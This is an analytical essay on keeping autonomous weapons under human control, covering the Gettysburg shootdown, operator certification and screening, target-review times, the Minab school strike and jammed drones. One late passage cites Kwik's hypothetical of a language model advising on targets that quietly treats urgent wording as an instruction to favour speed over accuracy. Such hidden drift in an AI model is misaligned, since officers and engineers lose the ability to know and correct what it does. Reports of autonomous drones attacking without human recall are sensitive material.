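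Investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to him. He had low situation awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Investigators also found that sailors and officers across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but "failed to apply formal forceful backup, as expected, trained on, and certified" (quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

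The group was therefore certified in the behaviour that later failed. Its tests may have been too easy, or people who spoke up in August may have stopped doing so under fire among colleagues they hardly knew. Public accounts don't seem to show whether the August exercise included a hidden IFF failure, jets returning during a change of watch, or a commander giving a mistaken order. The exercise could not have tested December's faults or the effect of the weeks the group spent apart.

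Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the cumulative risk from the state of the group's equipment and its proficiency. A certificate could require such an assessment by listing the conditions for it to remain valid. It might lapse if the air-defence ship spends more than a set number of days away from the group, or if IFF becomes unreliable. The commander would then have to retest the crew, restrict its authority to fire, or accept the risk in their own name.

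The case also shows that planting wrong labels is not enough to test a crew. Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and people concluded that they were missiles. They took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy, when it was partly evidence of a broken system. Examiners should therefore also remove correct information without warning and see whether the crew notices.

### Certification instead of control

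Hodges decided to fire, so the weapon was under a person's control in the ordinary sense. The engineer Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 for requiring "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. People would still make the strategic decisions about what to attack. Rigorous tests would have to show that an autonomous weapon identifies targets at least as well as people do, and an operator's last-minute approval would no longer be the main safeguard.

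Her proposal has one advantage when testing for rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier mislabels fewer than 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 correct results in a row. A computer can process that many recorded or simulated tracks quickly, but no crew could do so in a career. A fixed version of the software also isn't subject to fatigue or loss of skill between tests, as a crew is.

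The figure applies only to tracks like those in the test, and an enemy will try to produce different ones. Even 1 error in 10,000 would have meant about four friendly aircraft mislabelled over the 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 war, if each sortie gave the system one chance to err. Certification alone doesn't settle who is responsible for such errors. Officials who approved the weapon years earlier could not have known the circumstances, and the operator would have had little say. Certification therefore works better as a condition for using a weapon than as a replacement for someone who can stop it.

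If a person remains involved, testers have to examine the person and the system together, because separate results can't simply be combined. Suppose software mislabels 20 of every 1,000 friendly tracks as missiles, and crews catch 90% of planted errors. These figures suggest that crews will miss 2 errors per 1,000 friendly tracks. But if the software's real errors occur mostly when an aircraft's IFF reply is missing, crews will lack the same evidence. If they catch only half of the errors, they will miss 10.

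The Navy has in the past used a shore-based test bed that simulates a strike group under air attack to check whether its combat systems work with each other. Foster, Flory and colleagues reviewed this arrangement in 2008, when a dedicated committee set the requirements for certification. Equipment can pass this test, and a crew can pass its exercise at sea, without anyone learning what that crew does when that equipment fails with no obvious sign. After the Gettysburg shootdown, Navy officials said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. They had spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis combat system and begun 15 training initiatives.

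Those corrections raise the question of whether a software update should void a crew's certificate. Gettysburg already had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), so new software does not guarantee better performance. But voiding the certificate with every update, like requiring long retraining, would give crews a reason to delay installing corrections they need.

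American aviation regulators grade the differences between variants of an aircraft from A to E. At level A, pilots only have to read about the change. Level E requires a new type rating, the qualification to fly that type of aircraft. A force could grade weapon updates in the same way. A new colour on the display would not affect the crew's certificate, while a change in how a mode behaves would require a short check at the console. A retrained classifier would suspend the certificate until the crew had caught planted errors on the new version. In the meantime, the crew might keep working with a second person approving each engagement.

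After a major update, the errors a crew caught earlier are evidence of its competence only to the extent that the new version makes similar mistakes. If a new classifier arrives every six months and the crew faces ten planted errors on each version, even catching all ten may show only that the crew misses no more than about a quarter of such errors. A force that wants to update faster has to test more often or pool results from every crew that uses the same version.

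## Aptitude tests and recurring psychological assessment

A crew that catches every planted error in June can be unfit to take a watch in November because one member has hardly slept or is drinking heavily. Competency tests also come late, since a force has already paid for the training by the time someone fails. Armed forces therefore assess people as well as performance, for four purposes that people calling for "psychological testing" of operators tend not to distinguish.

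| Purpose | Question | Status for weapons operators |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who is likely to learn the job? | In use, through entrance and aviation tests |
| Medical screening | Who has a condition that rules them out? | In use, for example for drone pilots and nuclear duty |
| Fitness for a watch | Is this person rested and well enough tonight? | Rest rules and self-reporting exist; routine measurement is mostly a proposal |
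| Periodic review | Is someone already in post still fit? | In use for nuclear duty; elsewhere mainly general health checks |

Aptitude tests and recurring psychological assessments measure different things, and their consequences should differ as much. An applicant who does badly on an aptitude test can take another job, but an operator who is tired at a recurring assessment needs a night's sleep and should not lose a career over it.

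Asking operators whether they are tired is a poor check. In a laboratory experiment published by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues in 2003, people who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks did as badly on some tests as people who had stayed awake for up to two nights, yet rated themselves only slightly sleepy. A ten-minute reaction test before a watch can pick up such sleep loss, but someone with quick reactions may still misjudge a doubtful track.

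### Who proposes recurring assessment

The idea of psychologically testing weapons operators is at least as old as the Vincennes shootdown, after which the US defence secretary announced such testing for Aegis operators. Yet nobody seems to have published a detailed scheme for periodically reassessing the operators of autonomous weapons, though the closest proposals cover parts of one.

Deveraux (2026) wants the US military to certify operators of lethal autonomous weapons. Soldiers would earn a skill identifier, a code on their record, through coursework and evaluated missions in a simulator. His proposal, modelled on the Army's programme for joint fires observers, does not include a psychological assessment. The *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency*, from the military AI research project AutoPractices, recommends continuous training in questioning a system's output. It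 also suggests "modelling user stress and fatigue" when designing systems and interfaces, which would build a fitness check into the console. Its training measures do not include an aptitude test.

The closest proposal to recurring psychological assessment is the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) framework for testing human-machine teams. It would assess a person's "psychological traits, physical abilities, attitudes, cognitive resources, and mental workload or fatigue". Evaluators would use these measures to find out why a team fails. To turn them into a rule for operators, a force would still have to decide how often to test, who sees the results, and which results require removing an operator from duty.

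### Choosing drone crews

The US Air Force first staffed its drones by retraining pilots of crewed aircraft. That became too expensive as demand grew, and in 2009 the service set up a course for people with no flying experience. It tests applicants for aptitude and separately screens them for disqualifying medical conditions.

Applicants take the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test and a computerised test of basic aviation skills, and must meet the same aptitude standards as applicants for crewed aircraft. The medical screening includes an examination, a review of records, psychological tests and an interview. The psychological tests have no pass mark. A licensed psychologist weighs the results and decides whether the applicant has a disqualifying condition.

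Two validation studies found that the aptitude scores predict success in drone training about as well as in ordinary pilot training. Evidence for personality tests is weaker. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported in 2012 that adding personality scores raised the share of trainees whose result they classified correctly from 57.1% to 75.2%. But the sample was small, and the inventory has 30 narrow scales. If the researchers tried them all, one or two would probably have looked useful by chance. Rose, Barron and colleagues, using a different inventory in 2014, found that personality scores did not improve predictions of who would complete the course.

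Completing the course is also a limited measure of success, because it shows that someone can learn to operate a drone but gives little evidence of how they will perform after hundreds of quiet shifts. In a study published in 2014, specialists from the Air Force, Army and Navy rated 115 skills and traits for drone pilots and judged 78 at least moderately important. Existing military tests measured 57 of those 78. Vigilance, the quality a supervisor of automation most obviously needs, was among the 21 they did not measure.

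The same research programme, SUPer, produced a set of tests for this purpose. Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, describes tests of mathematics, spatial orientation, critical thinking and memory for map locations, followed by exercises in a flight simulator. Participants also take psychological and personality tests, because the job often involves 12-hour shifts in front of a screen.

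Aptitude tests that work now may become less predictive as automation increases. As drones take off, land and navigate by themselves, hand-eye coordination matters less, and the Air Force would have to check again whether its scores predict anything useful. For missile crews, the best evidence is still the 1992 study of Patriot operators, in which aptitude had the most consistent effect on performance.

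### Distress among drone crews

Researchers have also studied the mental health of drone crews more closely than that of other weapons operators. In a study published in 2014, Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,094 members of Predator and Reaper crews. Of these, 10.7% reported high levels of distress and 1.6% reported severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Both rates were lower than in the team's 2010 survey and lower than among soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. About half of the crews did not respond, and they may have been better or worse off than those who did.

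Using a broader definition of PTSD, the team put the rate among drone operators at 4.3%, compared with 10–18% for troops returning from deployment. Fewer than 1% of drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records. A gap that large suggests that many operators with symptoms had not sought help, although questionnaires also pick up some people whom a doctor would not diagnose.

Pilots of crewed aircraft are a fairer comparison for drone pilots than returning infantry are. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the health records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 other Air Force pilots. They found a new mental health diagnosis or related counselling in 8.2% of the drone pilots and 6.0% of the others. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for factors such as age and previous deployments. Health records omit problems for which pilots never sought care, so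 the comparison is reliable only if both groups were equally likely to seek it.

Exhaustion seems more common than trauma. NPR reported in 2011 that an Air Force study had found burnout in nearly 30% of drone pilots. In the 2014 survey, crews named short staffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their worst sources of stress.

Distress can also affect how well someone supervises. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a review for the Air Force Research Laboratory, cites a simulation with unmanned ground vehicles in which more distressed participants were worse at detecting what they were supposed to find. This is a reason to look out for distress in crews, even when few crew members have a psychiatric condition.

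### The personnel reliability programme

The most complete existing example of recurring assessment is the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people whose duties involve nuclear weapons. Entry requires a background investigation, a review of medical and personnel records, and an interview. A certifying official, usually a commander, then decides whether the person is reliable enough for those duties.

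After that, evaluation is continuous. Supervisors, colleagues and medical staff report anything that might affect a person's reliability, and members must report the same about themselves. Drug misuse, alcohol problems, suicidal behaviour, serious misconduct and negligence on duty can all lead to removal. A medical condition or treatment that impairs judgement can too, though often only temporarily. A commander can suspend someone who is taking a strong painkiller and restore them once the treatment ends. If the problem lasts, the commander withdraws the certification.

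Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford, collected the programme's figures in a 1991 article. In the mid-1970s it covered nearly 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 of them a year, or roughly 4%. The figures show that commanders were willing to remove people, but not how many of those 5,000 would have done any harm or how many unreliable people remained.

In 2014 the Air Force discovered that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, all of them certified as reliable, had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators implicated nearly 100 officers. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, said officers felt driven to score 100% because commanders used the scores to decide promotions.

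The nuclear programme guards mainly against theft, sabotage and unauthorised use, and it works alongside a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon is more likely to do harm by accepting a wrong label than by any deliberate act, and a sober, loyal and contented operator may still make that mistake. The programme's questions about character are therefore less relevant to these supervisors. Its most useful feature for them is the temporary suspension, which lets someone stand down for a week without a mark on their record.

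### Can a test find people prone to complacency?

Brady and colleagues pooled earlier studies to see which abilities and traits are associated with good performance. The table gives the average correlations for working with automation, monitoring (such as watching for rare signals), and doing several tasks at once. *Working memory* is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. *Attentional control* is the ability to shift and hold attention. The studies mostly measured it by asking people to rate themselves.

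| | With automation | Monitoring | Several tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Attentional control | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Spatial ability had the strongest correlation with how well people performed when working with automation, at 0.52. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a correlation of 0.40 with monitoring performance, but Brady and colleagues found no studies that examined it in work with automation.

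A correlation of 0.43 is respectable for a selection test and leaves a great deal unexplained. If both measures follow normal distributions, the chance that someone in the upper half for working memory is also in the upper half for performance is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.43)}{\pi} \approx 64\%$$

More than a third of the people with better memories would therefore land in the worse half at the console.

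Brady and colleagues also wanted to estimate the correlation with complacency but found too few comparable studies. Some individual experiments link better attentional control to less complacency. Tests of sustained attention seem well suited to the task because they make people watch for rare events, but little research has linked their results to work with autonomous systems. One obstacle is that laboratories can seldom pay participants to sit through hours in which nothing happens.

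Researchers have used questionnaires to try to measure the attitude behind complacency. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a scale of "complacency potential", based on how much people say they trust everyday automation such as cash machines. A newer questionnaire measures belief in perfect automation, with statements such as "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance". Brady and colleagues found that people with such high expectations tended to trust automation more, but a person can trust a reliable system without being complacent.

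Personality scores are even harder to use. Conscientious people did better at monitoring but slightly worse when doing several tasks at once, and in one experiment they relied less on automation when the workload was high and performed worse as a result. Selecting for conscientiousness might therefore improve how crews perform on quiet watches but make them less able to handle a saturation attack. Agreeable people performed a little better with automation and trusted it more, but agreeableness could be a drawback when an operator has to tell a senior officer that an order is wrong.

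The results for proneness to boredom show how unsettled this research is. Brady and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.31 with performance, which taken literally means that people who bore easily did better. Their explanation, that boredom makes it hard to stay vigilant, implies the opposite. The figure is not a sound basis for selecting operators until someone has checked the direction of the correlation in the original studies.

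Memory and attention tests could raise the average quality of a crew, but no test has been shown to predict which operators will stop checking the machine's output. A force can learn more about that by planting errors in the output and seeing who misses them.

### Screening 1,000 operators

Suppose a force has 1,000 operators, of whom 20 are unfit for duty. It gives them all a questionnaire that correctly identifies 80% of the unfit operators and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The questionnaire flags 114 people, 16 of them unfit and 98 fit. Only about one in seven of those flagged is unfit because unfit operators are rare, just as most of a classifier's alerts are false where hostile aircraft are rare.

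If the force took all 114 off duty, the other 886 would have to cover their watches. Drone crews already complained mainly about short staffing and long hours, so the extra watches could cause some of the distress that the screening was meant to detect.

A second stage improves the screening. Suppose a psychologist interviews everyone the questionnaire flagged, correctly confirming 90% of the unfit as unfit but wrongly confirming 10% of the fit as unfit.

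| | After the questionnaire | After the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit operators identified | 16 | about 14 |
| Fit operators wrongly identified | 98 | about 10 |
| Share of those identified who are unfit | 14% | about 60% |
| Unfit operators missed | 4 | about 6 |

The interview spares 88 fit people but misses about two more unfit ones. These figures hold only if the interview's errors are independent of the questionnaire's. An operator who successfully hides a drinking problem on the questionnaire never reaches the psychologist, and one who is flagged anyway can hide it again in the interview. The second stage should therefore use different evidence, such as sleep records, a supervisor's observations or how well the operator catches planted errors.

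Repeated testing increases the number of false alarms. If errors are independent from year to year, a fit operator who takes the questionnaire annually has a 41% chance of being flagged at least once in five years. A force that acted on the questionnaire alone would therefore interrupt the careers of about two in five of its fit operators over that period. With the interview added, the chance that a fit operator is wrongly confirmed as unfit over the same five years is about 5%.

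### When careers depend on the answer

People conceal problems when they could lose their job for admitting them. In a study published in 2011, Christopher Warner and colleagues compared the routine health screening of US soldiers returning from Iraq with an anonymous survey of soldiers from the same brigade. Reported rates of depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts were two to four times higher in the anonymous survey. If concealment halved the number of unfit operators caught by the questionnaire above, the questionnaire would flag 106 people, of whom only 8 would be unfit.

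Test designers can partly limit faking. The US Army's personality test makes people choose between statements that sound equally desirable, so the flattering answer is less obvious. Some psychologists also argue that presenting oneself well is a social skill and does not make a test less useful for selection. That may be true for applicants, but not for an operator who hides exhaustion. For people already in post, a force would do better to separate treatment from discipline, make short suspensions routine, and return people to duty promptly, so that they lose little by admitting a problem.

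Tests can also exclude some groups more than others. Men score higher than women on average in some tests of spatial ability, the quality that best predicted performance with automation. If the difference is half a standard deviation, a cut-off that admits 20% of male applicants would admit about 9% of female applicants.

Different pass rates for men and women do not by themselves prove that a test is unfair. If men and women with the same score do equally well at the console, the test predicts equally well for both. RAND researchers concluded in 2010 that the Air Force's officer test was a valid predictor and not biased in this sense. No comparable study of people who supervise weapons seems to exist, and a force should do one before it relies on a spatial test. Spatial skills also improve with training, so the force could let applicants practise before they take the test.

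### Weak prediction and misplaced blame

How well a test must predict performance depends on the test's purpose. If working memory correlates with performance at 0.43, a force that has ten applicants for each place and selects those with the best working memory can expect its recruits to perform about 0.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. With two applicants for each place, the gain falls to about 0.34 standard deviations. Either gain would be worth having, even though the test misjudges many individuals.

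Although the same test helps to choose among applicants, a low score is a poor reason to remove someone already in the job. This is partly because serving operators resemble each other, so the test may barely distinguish between them. The IQ scores of US Air Force pilot trainees have a standard deviation of 6.6, compared with 15 in the general population. If operators' working memory varied as little, and the original studies had used people as varied as the general population, the correlation of 0.43 would fall to about 0.21 among operators.

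Roberto Rona and colleagues tested mental health screening in a randomised trial with more than 10,000 British troops who had returned from Afghanistan. Screening followed by tailored advice did not reduce the number with mental disorders or lead more of them to seek help. This result concerns treatment, so it doesn't rule out using screening to keep unfit people off watch, but anyone proposing annual questionnaires for operators should explain why theirs would work better.

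The last objection is that testing operators blames them for faults in the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that urges Congress to act on autonomous weapons, argues that automation bias, short decision windows and machine speed "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". If that is right, selecting operators with better memories would change little. Aptitude tests would not have helped the sailors on Gettysburg discover that their identification equipment was failing.

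Even at a well-designed console, someone who has been awake for 24 hours will miss more than someone who has slept. A force can test operators without blaming them if it also examines the results by unit, shift and console type. One exhausted operator in a battery needs rest, but if half the operators are exhausted, the commander needs to change the watch schedule. The drone surveys, for example, traced much of the distress to staffing and hours. Screening only for unfit individuals would have sent some of those crew members to a clinic and left the others to cover their shifts.

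## Time, authority and the limits of a trained operator

A rested, well-trained operator at a good console may still be unable to stop a wrong attack. The claim that human-machine teaming keeps weapons under human control depends on five premises:

1. The operator is informed about the target and about what the system is doing.
2. The operator is competent to judge the system's output.
3. The operator has time to judge it.
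4. The operator has the authority to refuse, and superiors who will back a refusal.
5. The system obeys.

Good displays help keep operators informed, but the crew of USS Vincennes misjudged an airliner even though their consoles showed its altitude correctly. Training and tests can make operators more competent. However, nobody has measured how many of a weapon's real errors a trained crew catches.

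All five premises have to hold in the same engagement, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. An expert with four seconds to decide is not much better placed than a novice. If each premise held in 90% of engagements and the failures were independent, all five would hold in only 59%. But failures probably cluster, because haste also leaves operators less informed and commanders less patient with objections. Clustering would raise the 59%, but several premises would fail at once in some engagements.

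### Seconds per target

US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. That is one every 86 seconds on average. The Cipher Brief reports that a platform in Ukraine called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, which works out to one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate the Avengers targets before anyone attacks them.

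Neither figure is the time a person spent on a target. Reviewers work in parallel, and they can check some targets long before the attack. If all the reviewing took place during the campaign itself, the average time for each review would be

$$t = \frac{n\,T}{N\,k}$$

where $n$ is the number of reviewers on duty at once, $T$ is the period, $N$ is the number of targets and $k$ is the number of separate reviews each target gets. The table applies this to 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The staffing figures are illustrative, since Central Command has not published its own.

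| Reviewers on duty | One review per target | Two reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 200 | 4 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These times are upper limits. Reviewers take breaks, and if they reject half of what the software proposes, they must review 2,000 candidates to get 1,000 targets, which halves the time for each. The pace may also rise. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in an hour. At that pace, 50 reviewers would each have three minutes per target.

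Whether three minutes or 72 is enough depends on what the reviewer has to find out. Comparing a set of coordinates with a picture may take a minute. Checking whether a ten-year-old record still describes the site means finding recent images and perhaps asking someone who knows the area. If that takes two hours per target, a thousand targets need 2,000 hours of work. Doing it all on the day would take 84 people working for 24 hours without a break, while ten people working 40 hours a week could do it in five weeks beforehand.

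For fixed targets, commanders largely decide how much time reviewers get by setting staffing levels and choosing when to attack. A missile crew can't gain time this way because it can't review a missile before it appears. Arguments about the speed of modern war often treat these cases alike, although only the missile crew faces a time limit that its own side can't change.

### The school in Minab

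On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

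The school had once been part of that base. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

American forces also used AI in the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that the Maven Smart System combined intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

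The only accounts of how the school came to be on the strike list come from unnamed officials, and the two main ones differ. CNN's sources said that the target-development system contained warnings that some records were years out of date. A Greek summary of the report, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), adds that a site with such a warning could join the list only if a senior officer approved it. Senior commanders approved some of these sites, and two sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026).

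Bloomberg's sources, describing an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

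According to CNN, people with authority overrode a warning. Bloomberg reports that people waited for a warning that the software never gave, which would be a case of automation complacency. Both could be true if the databases held warnings that Maven did not pass on to its users, but no public evidence settles whether this happened. Training reviewers to question Maven might have helped with the failure Bloomberg describes, but it would not stop senior officers from going ahead after seeing a warning.

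Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only carried forward an entry people had made years before. It is also not public whether the last person to approve the strike saw a warning, or how long that person looked. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and no release has been confirmed since.

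Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. Haste can explain why nobody caught the error in February, but not why it had gone uncorrected until then. An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, almost seven years before the assault, and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

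### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and The Guardian published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, software that marked people as suspected members of armed groups. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to +972, the officers mainly checked that the person was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

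The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems are tools for analysts, who must verify each target independently. No logs of review times are public, so the 20-second figure rests on one officer's recollection of one stage of the war. Hehir's broader statement that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on each strike gives no further evidence.

If the officer's account is accurate, lack of time may not have been the main problem. He said he handled dozens of targets a day, and even 100 would take only 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. He may have had other duties, but the figures suggest that he kept checks to 20 seconds because his superiors expected it, not because he had no time for longer ones. A longer check would also have achieved little if he only had to confirm the person's sex, because that can't show whether the software has wrongly marked a man as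 a fighter.

### What happens to an operator who refuses

Many operators are formally allowed to decline to fire or to approve a target. The law of war gives them some support, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order. But a ten-year-old record is a reason for doubt, and doubt doesn't make an attack manifestly unlawful, so an operator who is merely unsure depends on superiors who are willing to wait.

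A missile crew may hold fire for fear of an inquiry, but the safest course for a target reviewer is usually to approve. Rejecting a target leaves an immediate gap in the day's list, while a wrong approval may not come to light for months, if ever.

Counting targets makes this worse. Israeli officers told +972 that superiors shouted at them for more targets and that they felt judged on how many they produced. Hehir says that some military interfaces set high quotas and reward units with points that buy more weapons. Under one such scheme in Ukraine, drone units earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange them for equipment. This may be a sensible way to send scarce drones to the units that use them best, but even a sound decision to hold fire because a target might be a civilian earns the crew no points.

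An operator with doubts also needs someone to ask. American forces had built up teams to advise on civilians near a target, and required confirmation that the target was a lawful military objective before approving a strike (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Straight Arrow News reports that the Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the Iran war, though it later refilled a handful of the posts.

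There is very little evidence about what happens to operators who reject a machine's recommendation, and no published study seems to have followed their careers. The nearest recent example is Jeffrey Kruse, a general who lost his post as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after press coverage of an agency analysis that undermined President Trump's account of how effective American strikes had been. A source told CNN, in a report that Egypt Independent reprinted, that the White House and the defence secretary were upset with the agency's leadership. Kruse was not refusing to fire, and the timing doesn't prove why he lost the post, but junior analysts could reasonably conclude that unwelcome findings might put their jobs at risk.

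Blame for wrong shots has been inconsistent. The captain of Gettysburg lost his command, and a board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director in 2003, but the captain of Vincennes later received a medal for his service in command of the ship. An operator can't predict from this record which mistakes a superior will forgive.

Authority is also useless unless the person holding it has some reason to doubt. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might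 have changed the outcome, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

There are other mistakes that no operator could be expected to foresee. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines officers who consult a language model about targets. Under pressure they word their requests urgently, and the model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy. Neither the officers nor the engineers know that it does this. Kwik proposes that forces report and analyse each such failure so that later users know about it. The same reporting system could protect operators who reject a recommendation, because their refusal would be treated as information about the software instead of as obstruction.

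A commander can also examine the refusal rate. Suppose the software's recommendations are wrong 2% of the time and a unit has approved 500 out of 500. If errors are independent, the chance that all 500 were right is

$$0.98^{500} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 24,000. The unit has almost certainly approved some wrong targets, and the commander should find out whether its reviewers can't see the errors or don't feel free to object to them. Setting a quota for refusals would be a mistake, however, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound targets.

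### When the link fails

An operator's refusal has no effect if the weapon can't receive it. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their controllers, so designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when its link fails.

| When the link fails, the drone | What people still control | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Returns or lands | Everything, since no attack follows | The enemy can stop it by jamming |
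| Continues to a target the operator has chosen | The choice of target, but nobody can call off the attack | Nobody can react if the scene changes |
| Searches for a target itself | Only what people set before launch, such as the area and type of target | Nobody can correct a wrong identification |

Many drones already fly the last 500 metres to their target by themselves. At 100 kilometres an hour that takes 18 seconds, in which a civilian could walk into view or a soldier could surrender. Still, the operator has chosen the target and loses control only for those seconds. When a drone searches for its own target, the operator doesn't judge that target at all.

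Both sides have reportedly used drones of this last kind, and Homeland Security Newswire describes a case from each. In June 2026 a Ukrainian developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that ten "Terminator" drones had lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its wreckage contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Kokhanovskyy has a reason to promote his product, and the Ukrainian commanders were drawing an inference from the wreckage of an enemy drone, though a missing antenna is fairly strong evidence that nobody could have called the drone back. The Cipher Brief says that full autonomy remains rare in the war.

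Engineers can also keep a drone under human control by connecting it to its operator with a fibre-optic cable. Both armies fly such drones. An enemy can't jam the cable, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Control can also fail without enemy interference. In a US Navy test that Hehir describes, a drone was out of human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize.

### Approve, command, relax or ban

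Critics of targeting software say that human approval becomes a formality at this speed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a safeguard can survive in name when there are more targets than anyone can review. An approval that never changes the outcome may be worse than none, because it makes the process look supervised and leaves the reviewer formally responsible. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn told Congress much the same in September 2026. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

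But commanders who attack fixed sites can slow down, hire reviewers or check the records earlier, so high volume can make approval meaningless but does not have to. The critics have a stronger case on incoming missiles, because extra staff cannot give a crew more time.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that humans exercise control earlier. They think meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail, so it becomes more limiting as machines grow more capable. Their alternative builds on *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to act. Mission command has four functions: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. The idea is well suited to jammed drones because only monitoring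 requires a working link, and a commander can do the rest before launch.

Mission command works among people because subordinates understand the purpose well enough to depart from the plan when it stops serving that purpose. A drone given a search area and a list of target types can't recognise that its commander would not want a particular attack. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. If the reports are right, the error at Minab arose in planning, and senior officers, not a hurried operator, let it through. Control at the planning stage is therefore only as good as the checks people make there, and a commander who sets the intent for 1,000 strikes may know nothing about most of them.

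British defence officials were considering whether to drop the rule that people must always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official said that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop".

The case for relaxing the requirement for human approval is strongest in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming drones without anyone approving each shot, and The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. Requiring people to stay near the front also leads to deaths. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week.

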